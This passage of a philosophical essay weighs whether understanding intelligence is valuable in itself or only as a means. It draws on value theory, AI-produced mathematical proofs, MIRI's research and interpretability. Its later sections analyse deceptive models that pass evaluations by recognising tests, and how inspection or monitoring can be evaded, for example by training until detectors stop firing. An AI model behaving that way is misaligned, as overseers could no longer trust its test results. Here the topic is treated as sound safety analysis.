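This need not count against Sutton, who wrote that only the use of more computation matters in the long run, because many new methods help only when there is a lot of computation to use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Sutton recommended methods of this kind. Kaplan's claim does rule out a cruder version of the bitter lesson, in which researchers only have to wait for bigger computers. They also have to find the methods, and one can fairly ask how well they understand the ones they find.

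### Improvement by trial

Some researchers admit that they don't know why their improvements work. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google tested several small changes to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Some of the changes helped, but Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." The makers of many large models have since adopted one of these changes.

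A trial like this produces causal knowledge. If two training runs differ only in one component and one of them reaches a lower loss, the component made the difference, allowing for random variation. Changing the component is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it provides the same shallow sort of explanation as a drug trial. The shallowness matters when conditions change. Someone who had tested Davidson's imaginary technique only in the small run would have had no reason to expect its effect in the large one.

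Engineers can also use a method successfully while being wrong about why it works. In 2015, Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They thought it helped by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018, a group at MIT added random noise that made the distribution unstable again, and the networks still trained almost as well. The original explanation was probably wrong, but the technique had already become standard.

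Since 2024 programmers have held an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware in the shortest time. The record has fallen from 45 minutes to under three. The contest resembles the one McCarthy proposed for chess, which people could win only by using computation more efficiently. Entrants publish their code, but some of their improvements are better understood than others. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's settings, has a mathematical rationale, and people have since applied it to far larger models. Entrants found other gains by changing numbers until the time improved.

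Finding a better algorithm by trial counts as understanding only to the extent that the researcher can predict what would happen under other conditions. One sign of this ability is knowing which experiments are worth running. If an AI model and a group of human experts work separately on the same research problem, and the model finds an equally good method with half as many experiments, the model may understand the problem better.

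Blind trial and error would be unlikely to produce that result. A system that wastes fewer experiments must have some basis for its choices, and if people show understanding by what they can do, as de Regt holds, the result would be some evidence of understanding in the model. The result would also be consistent with a very good memory for what has worked before. Telling the two apart would require testing the model on problems where the usual methods fail.

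Either way, the people in the laboratory may not share whatever understanding the model has. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is roughly twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. If models choose more of the experiments, researchers may more often get a better training method, and good evidence that it works, without learning why. Breiman advised statisticians to get the accuracy first and then try to understand, and he did both himself in his hepatitis study. A laboratory whose models keep finding improvements may see little reason to pay anyone to understand them.

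## The case that understanding is good for its own sake

The people who run such a laboratory would still have a reason to understand its improvements if understanding has final value, meaning it is good for its own sake. Philosophers have argued in several ways that it has such value. Their arguments mostly concern knowledge or understanding in general, so anyone who uses them to defend explanation in AI must also show that they apply to intelligence.

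### Two worlds

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a method for finding out what is good for its own sake. Imagine that the thing exists entirely by itself, and ask whether its existence would still be good. Money fails this test. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher, used a similar method in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross listed virtue, pleasure, the matching of pleasure to virtue, and knowledge as good in themselves. His argument for including knowledge is really about understanding:

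1. Two worlds could contain the same virtue and the same pleasure, distributed in the same way, while the people in one of them understood the nature and laws of the universe far better.
2. The world with more understanding would be better.
3. The worlds differ in nothing else, so the understanding itself makes that world better.
4. Understanding is therefore good for its own sake.

Ross's argument depends on an intuition that not all careful people share. He asked whether anyone could doubt that, of two worlds equal in virtue and pleasure, the one with more understanding would be better. Moore came close to doubting it when he wrote in *Principia* that knowledge has little or no value by itself, although it is an essential part of greater goods such as the enjoyment of beauty. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good would call the two worlds equally good.

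The intuition may also come partly from usefulness, since understanding has usually led to cures and machines, which are hard to ignore when imagining a whole world. They are easier to set aside in a smaller case. Suppose a dying physicist asks whether her last experiment worked. A colleague could tell her the truth, or a falsehood that would please her just as much, and she will never use the answer. Most people would think the truth was better for her, which suggests that something besides use and pleasure matters. But she learns only "yes" or "no", so the case supports the value of true beliefs and not of understanding in particular.

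### More than a stock of true beliefs

Jonathan Kvanvig's book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) tries to show that understanding is worth more than the beliefs it contains. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, a survey of the debate, explains that Kvanvig asked whether knowledge is more valuable than its parts, such as truth and justification, and decided that it is not. Kvanvig then asked the same about understanding and decided that it is. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

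1. Someone who understands a subject has mostly true beliefs about it and also grasps how the facts depend on one another.
2. It is better to have the beliefs with this grasp than without it.
3. The grasp is not valuable merely as a source of more true beliefs.
4. Understanding is therefore worth more than the true beliefs it contains.

Philosophers who think truth is the only basic intellectual good deny that understanding has value beyond the true beliefs that come with it. On their view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a man who understands why his house burned down has more of the same good than someone who knows only that the wiring was at fault, because he also has many true beliefs about wiring, sparks and heat.

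Grimm uses an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll to show what is missing from this view. Achilles presents a simple argument to a Tortoise, who grants the premises but does not see that the conclusion follows. Achilles then asks him to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this too, and Achilles writes it in his notebook, but the Tortoise still does not see that the conclusion follows. Adding more truths to the notebook would never help him. A student who can recite Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration may be in the same position. She grasps the law when she can see that doubling the mass under the same force will halve the acceleration.

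If Grimm is right, a list of true beliefs, however long, can leave out what matters. He suggests that people who care only about truth should broaden their view and value a mind that gets the world right, since believing true sentences is only one way to do that. This revision seems sensible, and defenders of understanding can accept it, because understanding can be good for its own sake without having a distinct kind of value.

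Kvanvig's conclusion has a different weakness, because it doesn't show that understanding has final value. A working bicycle is worth more than a heap of its parts, but it is still only good for riding. Showing final value requires adding an intuition like Ross's or explaining where the extra value comes from. Kvanvig later suggested that understanding is valuable because it satisfies people's natural curiosity. Grimm wonders whether people instead want to make sense of the world because doing so is good. Kvanvig's suggestion would also give the same value to the false understanding of an astrologer who is sure he knows why his business failed. Grimm thinks there may be something good even in that, but a defender of explanation in AI wants more than a satisfying theory of intelligence that is false.

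A theory can improve understanding without being wholly true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes Catherine Elgin's example of Copernicus, who thought that the earth goes round the sun in a circle. The orbit is an ellipse, but people still understood the planets better after Copernicus than before. Early theories of intelligence will probably contain similar mistakes, but they could still have some of the intrinsic value of understanding.

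### Understanding as an achievement

Duncan Pritchard's argument, published in 2010, draws on the value that people place on doing things well:

1. An achievement is a success that someone owes to their ability, where they either overcome a significant obstacle or use a significant level of ability.
2. Achievements are good for their own sake.
3. Understanding why something is so is always an achievement.
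4. Understanding is therefore good for its own sake.

To support the claim about achievements, Pritchard asks readers to imagine choosing between merely getting what they want and getting it through an achievement, when the choice makes no practical difference. He thinks they would choose the achievement, and would be right to. To support the claim about understanding, he contrasts it with knowledge that comes easily. If a father tells his small child that faulty wiring burned their house down, the child may know that it did. But the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down. To understand that, it seems he would have to do some mental work of his own.

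Whiting (2012) replies in *Epistemic Value and Achievement* that understanding can be very easy to get. A gardener who walks past his lettuces and sees slugs eating them understands why they are failing. A father who sees his son knock over a glass understands why there is milk on the floor. Pritchard might say that even seeing the slugs takes significant ability. But then picking up a mug of tea could also count as an achievement, which his definition was meant to prevent.

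In Whiting's most damaging example, a gardener's son says that slugs are eating the lettuces. The gardener now understands why the lettuces are disappearing, but most of the credit belongs to the boy. Grimm makes the same objection in *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, a review of the book containing Pritchard's argument, using the example of a fire chief who explains a house fire to its owner. The owner does have to piece the story together, but Grimm points out that if that is enough for an achievement, a conspiracy theorist has achieved something too.

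These examples matter less for intelligence, because nobody is going to understand it that easily. Whiting's other objection does apply to intelligence. Whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about, so Pritchard's argument could show only that it is good to *come* to understand. Sitting on the summit of Everest is not an achievement, even though climbing it is. Winning a contest to make the world's largest rubber-band ball may have been worth something at the time, but being its winner thirty years later hardly seems to be.

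Suppose an AI system worked out a correct theory of intelligence and explained it clearly to anyone who asked. If the value of understanding lies in the achievement of working it out, people would have missed most of that value. On Ross's view they would have all of it, because the people in his better world understand more, however they came to. Ross's view seems more plausible here. Students who learn evolution from a good teacher did not discover it, but it would be odd to say that their understanding is therefore worth little in itself.

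### The espresso argument

In 2003 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued against the idea that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. An espresso that tastes good is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, if truth is what matters in a belief, a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable source.

Someone who thinks performance is all that matters in AI could adapt the argument:

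1. The value of a system lies in what it produces.
2. A good product is no better because somebody understands how the system made it.
3. Understanding a system that already performs well therefore adds nothing of value.

The claim about products seems right. If a neural network correctly finds a tumour on a scan, being able to trace the steps that led to the diagnosis doesn't make it more correct or change the patient's treatment. In McCarthy's pawn endgame, White's win is worth the same whether it comes from a human plan or from brute force. So it is a mistake to say that an explained result is better *as a result*.

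People who believe that understanding has final value think the value is in the person who understands rather than in the product. Two customers may drink equally good espressos while only one of them understands how pressure and heat bring out the flavour. Comparing the espressos cannot show whether that understanding is worth having. The adapted argument rules this out only by assuming that all the value is in the product.

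Zagzebski thought a belief was a state of the person who has it, not a separate product like a cup of coffee. She compared beliefs to actions, which can be better or worse depending on the motive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view implies that believing something out of love of truth is better than believing it for some other reason, just as saving a drowning child out of concern for the child is better than doing it to avoid having to talk to the police.

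The espresso argument is a stronger objection to Pritchard's view that an achievement is good because of how it came about. He can answer that history sometimes does matter. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be worth preserving for its own sake even though an identical pen would write just as well. But most cups of coffee and most outputs of an AI system have no such history.

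The analogy also leaves out that a reliable machine will probably make another good cup, but that is a practical benefit. Someone who cares only about final value faces the harder question of why the customer should understand coffee machines rather than something else.

### Grains of sand

Many truths seem to have no value. Nobody's life is worse for not knowing how many grains of sand are on a particular beach. Some explanations seem to have no value either. Grimm's example is understanding why a feather fell in one direction and not another. The explanation would involve physics and a detailed account of the air currents in the room, but few people would want it.

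If all understanding is good for its own sake, then so is understanding the feather. One can accept that it is good, but only very slightly, or hold that only some understanding is good for its own sake. Either way, anyone who thinks understanding intelligence is important has to explain how intelligence differs from the feather.

One reason to value understanding intelligence for its own sake is that a theory of it would be very general. Ross thought that knowing a general principle was worth more than knowing an isolated fact. A theory that explained how a child, a crow and a computer program solve problems would account for a huge number of facts, while an explanation of a feather's path accounts for one. The theory would also have to meet Kitcher's condition that unifying explanations not be so loose that they fit anything.

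This answer assumes that a general theory exists. Marr doubted that for much of the brain, and Sutton doubts it for the contents of minds. If they are right, a full explanation of how one trained network answers questions might be like the explanation of the feather, but much longer. The argument from generality would then apply mainly to how minds learn, which Sutton exempts from his doubt.

Another answer is that people would be learning about themselves. Some facts about a person are trivial, such as the number of hairs on her head, but people use their intelligence whenever they make plans, judge one another or try to understand anything. Someone who has no idea how thinking works is therefore ignorant of something central to her own life. This seems to be the strongest reason for singling out intelligence.

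The argument from self-knowledge applies less clearly to AI systems. A theory of human planning is self-knowledge, but a theory of how one company's network plans is self-knowledge only to the extent that people plan similarly. Differences can also be informative. People who use a global strategy in Berliner's endgame learned from the programs in Edmonton that there are other ways to solve it. This is a modest kind of self-knowledge, and they didn't need to understand the details of any program to gain it.

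Kitcher himself would object to looking for knowledge that is important no matter who is asking. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he compares scientific theories to maps. A geologist and a commuter need different maps of the same city, because which features matter depends on what the map is for. He argues that scientific questions, too, are significant because of people's practical needs and curiosity.

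Kitcher counts curiosity, as well as usefulness, as a source of significance. People who are curious about how minds work may value the answer for its own sake, as they value a friendship or a piece of music. But on his view they cannot claim to have found something that everyone ought to care about, because the subject would lose its importance if people lost interest in minds.

Some philosophers doubt that even true belief has value apart from what people want. Allan Hazlett treats the rule that people should follow the evidence as a convention, like a club's rule against eating peas with a spoon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that nobody can opt out of this rule the way they could leave a club. It contrasts the rule with the standards for good coffee, which a person who detests coffee can ignore.

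Interest in intelligence seems to be a matter of taste, like a liking for coffee. Others can fairly criticise someone who ignores strong evidence about how memory works. But if she has no curiosity about memory and studies medieval music instead, it is hard to see what she has done wrong. The value of understanding intelligence can be real without everyone having a duty to pursue it.

### Two ways to prove a theorem

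Mathematics is a good place to find out whether people want understanding for itself, because a proof settles whether a statement is true. If mathematicians still want something after that, they must want more than the truth of the result. A simple example shows what it might be. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to a square:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*²

One proof starts by checking that this holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for some number *n*, then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². The formula therefore also holds for the next number, and for every number after that. A computer can check each step.

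Another proof uses a picture that starts with one dot in the corner of a page. Three dots wrapped around it in an L shape make a two-by-two square, five more make a three-by-three square, and each new border needs two more dots than the last. Someone who sees this can guess what happens with cubes. Wrapping a layer of blocks around three faces of a cube with side *k* takes 3*k*² + 3*k* + 1 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 equals 3³. Algebra can give the same result, but the picture makes it easy to see why.

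William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, thought that proofs were valuable mainly for the understanding they give. His 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* discusses the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether it was. He wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

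He had learned this partly from his own mistakes. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual style. Other people began to leave the subject and advise students to avoid it, because they thought Thurston was solving all the open problems. He believed many interesting questions remained, but his papers had given people answers without teaching them how to think about the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain his way of thinking, and the field grew.

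### The machine proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved open problems, or made progress on them, across most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, of which it counted 63% as fully solved, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of the results was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics at the time. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician as saying that such work by a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

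Within two days, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts, had begun to collect mathematicians' responses. Xiaolei Wu found that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's field. On learning that one well-known conjecture was false, Wu thought, "not so surprising, perhaps, but how?" Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians had learned many new facts but that "the end goal must always be human understanding". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions deeply creative.

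Sauer's reaction shows that people can learn from a proof regardless of who or what found it. But a machine may provide a proof without an explanation. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued in August that people learn a good deal from such accounts. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes struggling with Jean Bourgain's papers when he was young, and coming to understand how Bourgain thought by working through them. Signs of effort in a human proof, such as an unusually careful step or an apologetic remark, show the reader where the difficult part is. Tao worries that an AI system can remove these signs and produce a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from.

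The gap between proving and understanding became much wider in November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which control how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library checked the proof and announced the next day that it was correct.

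Alpöge did not publish an explanation in English. He first said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke and said the real length was 60,000 pages, most of which he guessed were unnecessary. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

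McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI had released in October and checked with a computer that they were internally consistent, but he admitted that he did not understand any of them. Checking gave him some reason to trust the proofs, but not the insight that Thurston cared about.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also lets mathematicians use its consequences without understanding it. One of them concerns a standard estimate, li(*x*), of the number of primes up to *x*. For every *x* of at least 2,657, the true count differs from the estimate by less than

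√*x* × log *x* / (8π)

where log is the natural logarithm. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than about 1.1 million. Anyone can now rely on this guarantee, as well as on the many other theorems that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". When Buzzard still wants to know why the hypothesis holds, he wants something that these consequences do not give him.

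De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs they can follow and share. Traditionally, a mathematician could go through a proof and see for herself that the theorem was true. Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even after a computer had verified it. This is a sensible standard for publication, but the Riemann hypothesis is proved, and calling the proof incomplete or empty should not cast doubt on that.

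Mathematicians have long acted as if a valid proof could still be unsatisfying. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the law of quadratic reciprocity, a basic theorem about squares and primes, and then found several more proofs of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has been working on a separate, human proof of the hypothesis. Masullo's manuscript is 940 pages long, and he admits that it is far from ready. If he or someone else completes such a proof, mathematicians will probably study it eagerly, although it will not change whether the hypothesis is true.

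### What the mathematicians' wishes show

Many mathematicians clearly want to know why a theorem is true even after they know that it is. It is less clear that they want this for its own sake, because some of them have practical reasons. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October proofs could do all sorts of new things with them, some of practical value. Tao says that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory.

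Others fear for their profession. Henry Wilton complained on Proofs and Prompts that open problems had given mathematicians long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject. These concerns are serious, but someone with no interest in why theorems are true could share them.

To separate the motives, suppose that AI systems could find and develop every application of the Riemann proof, and that mathematicians' jobs were secure. Aaronson recognises this possibility when he says that usefulness is a reason for people to understand the proofs unless they are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. Someone who cares only about applications should be happy to leave both to AI. I suspect many mathematicians would still want to know why the hypothesis is true, and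 they would then want understanding for its own sake.

That would still not prove that understanding has final value, because people can want worthless things for their own sake, such as the world's largest rubber-band ball. John Stuart Mill suggested that the best judges of two pleasures are the people who have experienced both. Mathematicians have had results both with and without an explanation, so perhaps their preference deserves some weight. But they are a biased sample, because people who dislike asking why tend not to become mathematicians.

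The evidence also comes from mathematics, and it shows that people can still want understanding after complete success in performance, as defenders of explanation in AI would hope. We can only guess whether people would feel the same about a system that correctly answered every question about human behaviour, though the argument from self-knowledge suggests that they would want an explanation at least as much.

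### How much it could weigh

Even if understanding intelligence is good for its own sake, other goods can outweigh it. Ross's argument doesn't help us decide when they do, because his two worlds are equal in everything else. Comparing them shows that understanding has some value, but not how much pleasure or health it would be worth giving up to get it. Ross thought that no gain in knowledge could justify deliberately failing to do one's duty.

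A mathematician who read ten pages of the 60,000-page Riemann proof every working day would need 6,000 days, or 24 years at 250 working days a year. If Alpöge is right that most of the proof is unnecessary, a better version could be much shorter. Spending 24 years this way would be hard to justify to a patient if the mathematician would otherwise have done research that probably led to a treatment for her disease, but much easier to justify if the alternative was raising a benchmark score by a fraction of a point.

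People pay for understanding that has little practical use. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about 10 billion dollars, and few of its supporters expected knowledge of early galaxies to have practical benefits. This suggests that many people value understanding partly for its own sake, although legislators who vote for telescopes may also be thinking of jobs and national prestige.

A ten-year delay matters less for a theory of intelligence than for a medical treatment, because the treatment can't help people who died in the meantime, whereas most of the people who could ever enjoy understanding the theory will still be able to. So it will usually be right to meet urgent practical needs first. That is a reason to delay the search for explanations, but a poor reason to abandon it. If the value lies in each person who understands, a theory that schools could teach to millions would also be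 worth far more than one that only a dozen specialists could follow.

### If only machines understand

An AI system may one day have an explanation of intelligence that no person can follow. Whether the system would then understand intelligence depends partly on what understanding is. If understanding consists of abilities, as de Regt holds, a system that could correctly predict what would change under different conditions would have it. If understanding also requires conscious experience, nobody can yet say whether a machine could understand.

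Suppose a machine could understand. On Grimm's account, understanding is good because the mind that has it reflects how things in the world depend on one another. A machine's mind could do this as well as a person's, and perhaps better, so there seems to be no reason to deny that its understanding would be good for its own sake. Ross might agree if he were willing to count the machine among the inhabitants of his better world.

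The reasons for singling out intelligence support the opposite conclusion. If understanding intelligence matters because it is self-knowledge, a machine that understood human minds would not give people that knowledge. If it matters because people are curious, the machine's understanding would not satisfy their curiosity. They might take some comfort in knowing that the answer existed. Buzzard might take similar comfort if Claude could explain the Riemann hypothesis to another copy of Claude, but he would still not know why it was true.

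A machine could also explain what it understands. People could learn a theory of intelligence from a machine if they could follow it, just as Whiting's gardener understood what was happening to his lettuces once his son told him about the slugs. For some subjects, the shortest correct explanation may be too long for any human to follow, and nobody knows yet whether the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

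## The case that understanding is good because it is useful

Someone who values understanding only for its results has little reason to mind that nobody can follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, provided that machines can find its applications. On this view, what understanding is worth depends on what people could manage without it:

value of understanding = (chance of the result with it − chance without it) × worth of the result − cost of getting it

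Suppose that understanding a disease would raise the chance of a cure from 30% to 50%. As a means to a cure, that understanding would be worth a fifth of the value of a cure, minus the cost of the research. If someone found a way to screen drugs without understanding the disease that also gave a 50% chance, the understanding would lose all of that value, even though it would be as deep and true as before. Any value it had for its own sake would not change.

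### Aiming a rocket before Newton

In AI, the most urgent benefit people hope to get from understanding is safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argued for years that nobody could make a very capable AI system safe while the basic concepts were so muddled. MIRI's *2018 Update*, published under the name of its then director, Nate Soares, calls the remedy "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

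Soares uses infinity as an example. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor later compared infinite collections by pairing off their members. An endless list with eight extra items pairs off exactly with the original list, so adding 8 to infinity still gives infinity. But taking an endless list away from an endless list can leave nothing, eight items or infinitely many, so the subtraction has no definite answer. A student can now learn this without Cantor's talent.

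Soares thought that words like "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as "infinity" was in 1700. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and produced people who use birth control. Developers who train a system by rewarding good results could also end up with one whose aims differ from those they trained it for. To rule this out, they would need to know what it means for a system to have an aim, or even to reason about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits does reason about the world and Deep Blue did not, but Soares could not say exactly what the difference was.

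MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this sort of work in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue MIRI published. It is set in a world where people plan to fly to the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's physics. A researcher studies how to fire a cannonball around a perfectly round, airless earth so that it never lands. A sceptic objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. She replies that anyone who could aim a rocket at the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

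With Newton's physics the solution takes one line. The ball stays up if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away:

*v*²/*R* = *g*, so *v* = √(*gR*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

The same physics shows that a ball fired √2 times as fast, at about 11,200 metres per second, would escape the earth. An unrealistic problem can therefore lead to a realistic one. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the theory was not enough to reach the Moon, because many of the other problems were at least as difficult. The analogy also depends on intelligence having a compact theory, as gravity does. If much of intelligence is what Marr called Type 2, there may be no equivalent of the cannonball equation.

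Supporters of MIRI's research did not all expect the same thing from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments that people had run together:

| Argument | What the research would have to provide | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight into how AI systems can fail | It might speed up AI more than it helps safety |
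| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Without an exact theory, they are too remote from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough for building one safe system | Good reasoning may be too messy to have such a theory |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any AI system will do | Good reasoning may be too messy, and the demand is far greater |

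Precise specification requires only that people can understand and predict at least one system, while prediction requires that they can do so for every system. A theory of one safe design does not help if companies build something else. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent, is very close to the kind of work MIRI does but does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

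In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort from mathematical theory to building software it hoped would clear up the same confusions. Three years later Soares reported, in a statement MIRI circulated, that the new directions had "largely failed". By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first priority was public communication and policy. The team working on the older theory left MIRI that June to continue independently. At the end of the year MIRI (2024) said an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

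This is some evidence that the confusions were harder to clear up than MIRI had hoped, though it comes from one small organisation and is mainly a judgment of the work begun in 2017. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, has called the older theoretical work "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. MIRI decided that the understanding would probably come too late, not that it was unnecessary for safety. For someone who values understanding as a means, its coming too late is nearly as bad as its being unnecessary.

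### A system that recognises the test

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the other kind of understanding, which concerns particular systems. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argues that many of the risks of AI come from its makers' inability to see how it works. Training might unintentionally give a system a tendency to deceive. Developers can look for this by testing how the system behaves, but if it is deceptive, they should not trust its behaviour. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

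Some invented numbers show how serious this is. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model behaves well only because it recognises tests. If it recognises all of them, it will pass whenever a sound model would. After a thousand passes the chance is still 10%, because either kind of model would have produced the same record. Now suppose they can inspect the model's internal workings with a method that raises an alarm for 70% of such models and for 5% of sound ones. If there is no alarm, the chance that the model is deceiving them falls to

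(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.034

The developers have learned more from one inspection than from a thousand tests. This works only while the inspection stays independent of the training, which is why Amodei compares it to a hidden test set. Developers who trained a model until the inspection stopped detecting the fault might only teach the model to avoid detection. Even using the results to choose between models makes the inspection less reliable. If ten versions all had the fault and each had an independent 30% chance of escaping detection, at least one would escape 97% of the time.

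Amodei describes an experiment at Anthropic in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several others found it, some with help from interpretability tools. The experiment shows that the tools can be useful, but not that the teams needed them. He also admits a gap between knowing a model's parts and making it safer. He bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, but expected that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. On those forecasts, the MRI could easily arrive too late, as MIRI feared of its own research. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

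In almost all of the essay, Amodei treats understanding as a means to other ends. He mentions, for instance, that lenders cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Understanding the models could let lenders use them, but that benefit would disappear if the law stopped requiring explanations. He seems to value understanding apart from its results only near the end, where he writes that "we deserve to understand our own creations".

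### Whether testing could be enough

Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for Model Science* that testing AI thoroughly and watching it in use would not be enough to make it safe, because tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a model may pass by recognising the test. But they also mention aspirin, which doctors prescribed for over seventy years before anyone knew its mechanism. It is fair to ask why trials would be enough for aspirin but not for a language model.

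Testing without understanding works well for things that do not react to being tested, such as aspirin. An AI system may react, so the value of testing it depends on how reliably it can tell a test from real use. Suppose the deceptive model fails to recognise one test in a hundred, and misbehaves each time. Its chance of passing 500 independent tests is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A clean record would then reduce the developers' suspicion from 10% to less than 0.1%, and they would have little need to examine the model's internals.

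The 500 tests may not be independent. If they all share some artificial feature, a model that detects that feature will pass every one. Testers can try to remove such features without a theory of intelligence, but they cannot safely give a model a real chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does. Monitoring is similarly limited because it catches a fault only when the fault first shows. That is good enough when the first failure is a rude email, but not when it is irreversible.

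In a different reply, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) accept that people should look inside a model but deny that they need to find mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, they point to years of disappointing results and argue that the goal may be out of reach. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much, so it has to leave out most of the unusual cases, where a system is often most dangerous. They prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can measure, strengthen or suppress. They say researchers could, for example, check a model for honesty and make it more honest without tracing its individual circuits.

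Their argument about size is strong against anyone who wants a short account of everything a model does. It is weaker against someone asking a narrower question, such as whether a model acts differently when there are no signs that it is being watched, because the answer might be short even if the model is enormous. Their alternative also provides some understanding, because changing a pattern and seeing honesty increase is an intervention in Woodward's sense, even if the mechanism remains unknown. So they disagree with Amodei mainly about how much detail safety requires, and neither side thinks behaviour alone is enough.

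### From an idea to something measurable

Understanding might also lead to better engineering. In *Position*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Toronto argues that ideas should replace leaderboard gains as the measure of value in machine learning, and proposes a way to connect understanding with engineering. A researcher starts with an idea about how or why a system behaves as it does, usually worked out in a simplified setting. She then derives a "signature", a pattern that should appear in a realistic system if the idea is right, and designs an experiment to look for it, including cases where it should be absent.

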